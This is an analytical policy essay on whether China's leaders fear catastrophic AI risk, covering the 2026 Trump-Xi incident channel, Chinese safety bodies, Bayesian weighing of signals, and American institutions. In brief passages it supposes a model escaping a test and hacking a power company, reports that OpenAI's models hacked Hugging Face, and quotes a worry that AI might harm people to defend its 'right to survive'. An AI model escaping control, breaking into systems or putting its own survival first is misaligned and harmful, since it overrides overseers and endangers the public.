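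Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and starts breaking into computers at a Chinese power company. Chinese officials could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. Through such a channel, Washington could quickly tell them that it was an accident, which might also help them stop it. Bessent later described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel could help limit the damage from a loss of control, but it would not stop a company from building or releasing the model.

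CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. A "superintelligence dialogue" could therefore cover fraud or chatbots rather than AI that far exceeds human abilities. The term is now ambiguous in American documents, much as *anquan* is in Chinese ones.

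### Since September

The talks continued even as both countries tightened their export rules. In October China proposed its export controls on AI technologies, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks' purpose in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Chinese law's largest gap on catastrophic risk is in testing before release, so such an exchange could prove more useful than the channel. It would also suit CnAISDA, some of whose members test models, although the organisation is not known to have had any part in the talks.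 Trump had said in September that new guardrails might endanger the American lead.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details will decide whether the channel is useful. If officials have to report every incident that might matter, they will send too many warnings to read. If each side decides for itself what is serious, either could leave out the incidents that embarrass it most.

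In Shenzhen, Xi again asked for cooperation on the security risks of AI and for human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump then told NBC that the two leaders had discussed "SI" and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is too generous in presenting this as an agreement. Trump's remarks suggest only that both leaders liked the phrase, and Xi may not have used it.

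As of early December, neither government appears to have said whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place. The Shenzhen meeting may have replaced it, or officials may have met without announcing it. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is operating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

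### What talks during a race imply

Race rhetoric continued in 2026. In September, a few weeks before the summit, Trump told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). His administration, which had published the Action Plan, then proposed an incident channel to China. So the rhetoric did not prevent official talks, at least once both leaders wanted them, and the fourth step of the argument is too strong if it makes rhetoric the main reason for the earlier silence.

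Several other things had changed by 2026, so it is an imperfect test of whether race rhetoric had blocked talks. The two countries had a trade truce, and Trump wanted good relations with Xi. The dangers were also easier to see. OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer, and in September Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for shared rules or faster warnings. Race rhetoric may still have blocked talks in 2025, but if a trade truce and a few frightening incidents were enough to overcome it a year later, it was one obstacle among several and probably not the largest.

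Critics of the "race" rhetoric could make a more modest claim, that it keeps the talks shallow. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also promoted AI as a means of global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The results so far are consistent with this claim. Trump and Xi agreed to warn each other about accidents, while Amodei had asked governments to start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and to build ways to check compliance. But real competition would produce the same caution without the rhetoric, because a president who thinks AI decides which country is stronger has reason to avoid binding limits.

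The 2026 talks are also evidence about only one kind of contact, that between national leaders. Trump and Xi can meet whenever they like, and nobody in either government is likely to accuse them of disloyalty. A researcher at BAAI or an adviser who wants stricter rules in Beijing is much less protected from that accusation. The complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai was about people in that position, and a hotline between governments is not evidence that their position has improved.

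The talks show that Chinese leaders were willing to discuss AI risk in 2026 and accept a modest American proposal about it, after Trump had visited Beijing and while Xi was asking for looser chip controls. They also don't settle how ready China was to cooperate in 2025. No American official is known to have made an offer to CnAISDA in the spring of that year. Such an offer might have led to joint tests of dangerous capabilities, or only to another meeting without concrete results.

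## Whether the three show concern about catastrophic risk

TC260, CAICT and the founders of CnAISDA had all written about AI safety before the two governments resumed talks in 2026. Their reasons are harder to establish. Specialists in Chinese AI policy offer four explanations: real fear of a catastrophe, a desire to take part in international talks, the Communist Party's need for control, and a growth-first policy that safety language barely hinders. A government with many ministries can have all four motives at once, so the question is how much of China's behaviour each one explains.

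### Four explanations

MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that the concern is real by listing many Chinese statements. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, gives better evidence. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. He and his colleagues argued that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They wrote this before ChatGPT and the first AI safety summit, so they had little reason to write it for foreign governments. Gao also had access to the leadership. When Sheehan was writing, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. But in 2024 Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, so his concern was not a call for urgent action.

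Singer and colleagues prefer the second explanation for the government's part in CnAISDA. They think official backing came "primarily from aspirations for global participation", and they call the association a passport to important conversations. Sheehan explains China's signature at Bletchley similarly. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being cut out of international arrangements. By early 2025 the foreign safety institutes had formed a network and were running joint tests, but DigiChina noted just before the Paris launch that China's part in their meetings was still uncertain. The wish to take part explains very well why a body would have an English website and no known staff, but it explains less about TC260's framework, which is mostly instructions for Chinese developers.

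Sheehan and Singer give the third explanation when they list, among the fears behind Framework 2.0, that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". On this reading, uncontrollable AI is one of many threats to the party, along with online dissent and unemployment. The party is not afraid of AI in general. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on managing online discourse. Georgetown University researchers, introducing a translation of the official account, Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), judged that Xi saw AI more as an aid to the party's control of the internet than as a threat to it.

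The party's motive may not matter much for loss of control. Leaders who refuse to share power with other people are unlikely to want to share it with a machine, and they would need the same safeguards as anyone else. The motive matters more for misuse, because someone abroad could download a Chinese model and use it to make a pathogen that kills many people without threatening the party's rule, at least at first. It also matters for cooperation, since a party that wants to control information has a reason to hide its own accidents.

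The fourth explanation is that growth takes priority over safety. Sheehan quotes an old party saying that advisers often repeat in discussions of AI: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety comes second to growth in both China's domestic policy and its diplomacy. This explanation is the easiest of the four to support, but it is weaker evidence about sincerity than it seems, because a government can be truly worried about a risk and still decide that slow growth is the bigger danger. It does rule out a concern strong enough to make China give up much.

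### Scientists, companies and regulators

These explanations need to be assessed separately for different groups in China, because the evidence differs a lot between them. The evidence of concern is strongest for scientists. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by Chinese and American experts and officials. For China, Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for general AI, then used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured senior academics and people who advise the government. In both countries they found experts worried about intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. For example, Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory in Guangzhou, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right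 to survive".

The study shows that such views exist among prominent people in both countries, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out the debate over whether those risks are likely. A search for dismissive statements would presumably have found many too. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge this limit, describing their method as subjective and their findings as illustrative. They also found that the Chinese material dealt at length with AI output that breaks the party's rules on speech, a difference between the countries that fits the party-control reading.

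Research takes more effort than a statement. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI counted about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions, up from about seven in 2023. Between May and December 2024, the number of research groups with a sustained record in the field rose from 11 to 24. Most of the papers were about alignment and robustness, which also help companies sell reliable chatbots, so some authors may not have been thinking of catastrophe.

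Only five of the 24 groups belonged to private companies, although some company heads expressed concern. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the head of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Moonshot later signed neither the Chinese commitments nor the Seoul ones, so an executive's public statements are a poor guide to what the company will promise. Commitments may not reliably predict a company's actions either, since Moonshot reduced its model's hacking abilities in 2026 despite signing neither set.

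Regulators' concern is harder to judge because they publish in the name of a committee. China Media Project (2024) called AI seizing control the "final flourish" on Framework 1.0's long list, and described the framework as a roadmap or even a wishlist. It also noted that the CAC had required watermarks on AI-generated video since 2022, but that some companies removed them for paying customers and the authorities seemed to ignore this. The CAC has since begun to enforce its labelling rules. But if it could neglect a binding rule on a subject it cared about for two years, a line in a non-binding framework is weak evidence of what it would do about AI-assisted weapons.

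### What the leaders said

The top leaders matter most for the argument that the United States passed up a willing partner, and they have said the least. They made their first important statement in July 2024, when they called for an AI *anquan* supervision system in the reform programme from a party meeting known as the Third Plenum. The call appears alongside threats to public safety, and Sheehan adds that the leadership dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. So the clause was probably about large-scale dangers to the public rather than censorship, which counts against the party-control reading in this case.

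The follow-up was mixed. In the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI, a party study guide said that development must not come at the expense of safety. Many observers expected a Chinese body that would test frontier models, but AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA, the body China created, as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". This suggests that supervision was not the leadership's main aim.

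In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He hoped that rules would make AI a treasure cave rather than a "Pandora's Box". Two months later, in a speech on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, warned that AI could open "Pandora's box" and that unchecked competition could bring "gray rhinos". Writers sometimes list the two speeches as separate signs of concern, but Xie was evidently repeating the government's line, so together they are hardly better evidence than Ding's alone. Xie also used the passage to object to a "technological blockade", and neither image refers to a particular risk.

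The Politburo study session of 25 April 2025 is better evidence, because Xi was speaking to the people who run China. The official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has eight paragraphs, one of them on risk. There Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity, and called for faster work on laws and for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of the rest is about chips, software, data, talent and industry. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) interpreted the main message as being that developing AI is a top priority.

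The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* disagreed about Xi's paragraph on risk. Scott Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since the Politburo's first session on AI in 2018. Xi had not mentioned large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, came from computer vision, an older branch of the field. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leaders saw falling behind in AI as the existential threat.

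Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position in the same forum. They noted that such accounts normally give safety a sentence or two, so a whole paragraph was unusual. But Xi gave no concrete scenario, so they concluded that the speech amplified existing policy without redirecting it. This reading has held up best, because more than a year and a half later no binding rule is known to require a test for catastrophic risk. Toner's point about Zheng now looks weaker, because three months after the session Zheng warned in public that AI might exceed human control.

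Xi has since become more explicit. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular (*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina). He had used the phrase in January at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

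Arcesati is cautious about what it means, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used human control broadly, to include preserving people's own judgment. But Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which could reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves.

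Risk was one of the four main points in Xi's speech, and under it he objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported this as a rebuke to the United States over its limits on sharing technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, links the new emphasis on safety to the progress of Chinese models. In Lu's account, Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged. Now that these models are close to the frontier, the danger could start in China, and a country that wants to lead also has to address other countries' fears. This account supports both the first and second explanations, and Lu does not say which is right.

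### Growth at home and a new organisation abroad

China has put far more into spreading AI through its economy than into any of the three initiatives. The premier's 2025 work report confirmed the AI+ plan. According to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*, the government hoped to combine AI advances with the country's manufacturing strength and huge market. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that officials pushed adoption even harder after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models close to the Western frontier.

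The plan is good evidence for the fourth explanation but only weak evidence against the first, because a government would want the growth whether or not it feared catastrophe. AI+ also focuses on using models, which is in some ways less dangerous than a national project to build the most powerful ones, though putting AI agents into factories and power grids increases the harm they could do if they misbehave. The difference in effort is stronger evidence, since China has a national plan and a yearly commitment from the premier for adoption, but a network with no known budget for talks about catastrophic risk.

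China's diplomacy has a similar emphasis. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li had proposed (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The members, which include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, agreed to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The next day Xi presented the organisation as a response to the Global South's call, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

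Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She will not be convinced that it is working until a broader range of countries has joined.

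A government worried mainly about a runaway frontier model would want an organisation that included the other country building such models. The founding members that Xinhua names are mostly countries that will use AI built elsewhere. They have good reasons to want training and cheap models, and a right to a say in how the technology develops, but they have little influence over laboratories in Hangzhou or San Francisco. The new organisation therefore fits the second explanation best, except that China now wants to host the talks as well as take part in them.

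### How much a signal is worth

All this evidence points in different directions, and it is easy to be impressed by the length of a list. Probability theory offers a simple way to weigh it. An observer starts with prior odds, meaning the odds on some hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis could be that China's leaders fear catastrophic risk enough to make real sacrifices to reduce it. A framework that mentions uncontrollable AI is quite likely whether or not this is true, since a regulator has other reasons to publish a full list of risks. The ratio is then only a little above 1, so the framework should change the observer's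 mind only a little.

The numbers in the following example are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose the observer starts with even odds, or 50%. The framework had a 60% chance of appearing if the leaders are worried and a 40% chance if they are not, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1.2 for the company commitments and 1.3 for CnAISDA. If the three are independent, the observer can multiply all the ratios:

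1 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.34

Odds of 2.34 to 1 are a probability of 2.34 / 3.34, or 70%. But if anyone who had seen the framework could have predicted the other two initiatives, whether or not the leaders were worried, then those two add no evidence. Only the framework's 1.5 counts, and the probability is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 20% would end at 37% with independent signals and at 27% with repeated ones. This is one reason well-informed people can read the same three documents and disagree.

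A costly signal would be stronger evidence. Suppose a regulator blocked a profitable Chinese model for months because it had failed a test for weapons knowledge, and that this had a 30% chance of happening if China's leaders were worried about catastrophic risk and a 5% chance if they weren't. The block would be six times as likely under worried leaders, so seeing it would raise an observer's estimate that they are worried from 50% to 86%. That one act would be stronger evidence than all three initiatives together, even if the three were independent.

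The absence of a rule requiring tests for catastrophic risk is also evidence. If worried leaders would have had a 50% chance of requiring such tests by now, and unworried ones 10%, the absence has a ratio of 50 to 90, or about 0.56. Combined with the framework's 1.5, this brings the observer down to 45%, lower than at the start. A defender of China could fairly answer that such tests are immature everywhere, so even worried leaders would have had only a 20% chance of requiring them, which would put the observer at 57%. The two sides disagree about how soon a worried government would have acted, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

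### Why the three are not independent

In the example, independence means that once the observer knows whether the leaders are worried, learning of one initiative doesn't change how likely another is to follow. Independence fails if the same people write several of the initiatives or if they all have a common cause other than worry, and both are true here.

The three are only partly independent evidence of concern because they involve some of the same people and organizations. CAICT is the clearest case. It drafted the company commitments, belongs to CnAISDA, and led the revision of the commitments published under CnAISDA's name in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the experts on CnAISDA's website include Wei Kai of CAICT and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou also chairs a group on AI safety standards in which CAICT provides a vice-chair. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to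 Framework 2.0 and had signed the commitments nine months earlier.

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 prompted all three. TC260 wrote that its framework implements the Initiative, and Xue Lan presented CnAISDA as implementing it too. Once the top leader has put AI governance on the agenda, ambitious officials and institutes have a reason to produce something about it, whatever they privately think of the danger.

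The leaders' statements are not a separate source either. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the wording of the April 2025 account was almost closer to CnAISDA's Paris documents than to earlier party statements. Singer traces Xi's description of AI as a public good for all humanity to the international scientists' Venice statement, which Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had signed. Wagner and Zhou found mechanisms similar to Xi's monitoring and emergency response in the 2021 ethical norms, which a committee led by Xue wrote. Xi used almost the same wording again in July 2026.

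These echoes can also be read more favourably. If phrases from a small circle of worried scientists reach the Politburo, then the scientists have some influence, as Singer and colleagues hope. The echoes seem to be fair evidence that the scientists have access to leaders, but they are much weaker evidence that leaders share their worry, because speechwriters have many reasons to borrow phrases that sound right.

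The overlap is also only partial. The CAC and MIIT are separate parts of the state with their own interests, and CAICT cannot have simply copied the framework, since CAICT left out the weapons that TC260 had named three months earlier. The right estimate is therefore somewhere between the two calculations. If the framework keeps its invented ratio of 1.5 and the other two have ratios of only 1.1 each, the observer ends at 64%.

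### Acts that would be more telling

The following acts by China would be evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Each would require China to give up money, speed, secrecy or freedom of action, so it would be hard to explain as diplomacy or routine.

| Act | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The state requires tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control before release | No such rule known to be in force |
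| A regulator blocks a strong Chinese model because of a dangerous capability | No publicly known case |
| The government gives CnAISDA money, staff and the power to test models | No sign of it |
| The state stops companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models | No; the proposed export controls would license open-sourcing automatically |
| Leading developers promise to stop at a risk threshold | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have; DeepSeek and Alibaba had not by November 2025 |
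| A company gives up revenue or speed for safety | A few small cases in 2026, at Zhipu and Moonshot |
| Leaders limit their own use of AI | Joint statement of 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, without verification |
| Beijing makes a specific public proposal to Washington on catastrophic risk | None known; it accepted an American proposal for an incident channel |

Nearly everything that has happened falls in the lower half of the table, and companies made the clearest sacrifices, well after the three initiatives. The nuclear statement is the best candidate for a sacrifice by the leadership. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the two presidents issued it, calls it their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). But he admits that it may sound like diplomatic low-hanging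 fruit, and neither president had to give up a system he is known to have wanted.

The last row matters for the claim that China was ready to cooperate. When the two governments agreed in 2026 to resume their dialogue, Ambassador Xie said they should "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI. That could cover almost any safety measure. Tsinghua CISS, the centre that Fu Ying leads, wrote in an unusually frank assessment that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda for the dialogue and was leaving the Americans to propose many of the topics. Beijing may have had an agenda that it didn't publish. But a detailed Chinese proposal, for instance to exchange methods of testing for biological risks, would have been easy to make and much harder to dismiss than another warning about Pandora's box.

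Some of these acts may come soon. Schaefer expected Xi's July speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. But Arcesati warned that limits on access to Chinese open models could come from fear of catastrophe or from a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home. The export controls the government proposed three months later are consistent with either motive. A test for biological risk that applied equally to models for domestic use would be clearer evidence of concern about catastrophe, because protecting know-how would not explain it.

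### The same test for the United States

American institutions of the period deserve the same scepticism. The AI safety institute that the Biden administration announced in 2023 was stronger evidence of concern than CnAISDA, because it tested models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, which required its own staff. But the institute also sought prestige and influence, since it declared that it wanted to lead an international network on the science of AI safety, and the administration wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI.

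The American signal was also easy to reverse. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the institute's first director resigned soon afterwards. Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of the $11 million the United States had promised to the network of institutes was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety", but kept many of its core functions. If a Chinese leader had dissolved half of CnAISDA's programme in this way, American commentators would surely have taken it as proof that China's concern had never been real.

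The statements are no better as evidence. Wasil and Durgin quote an American congressman, Don Beyer, who said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, and four senators who wanted a framework against extreme AI risks. Like Yao's and Zeng's warnings in China, these statements appear sincere but did not commit the government to anything. In both countries, some scientists and politicians were more worried than the people who set policy.
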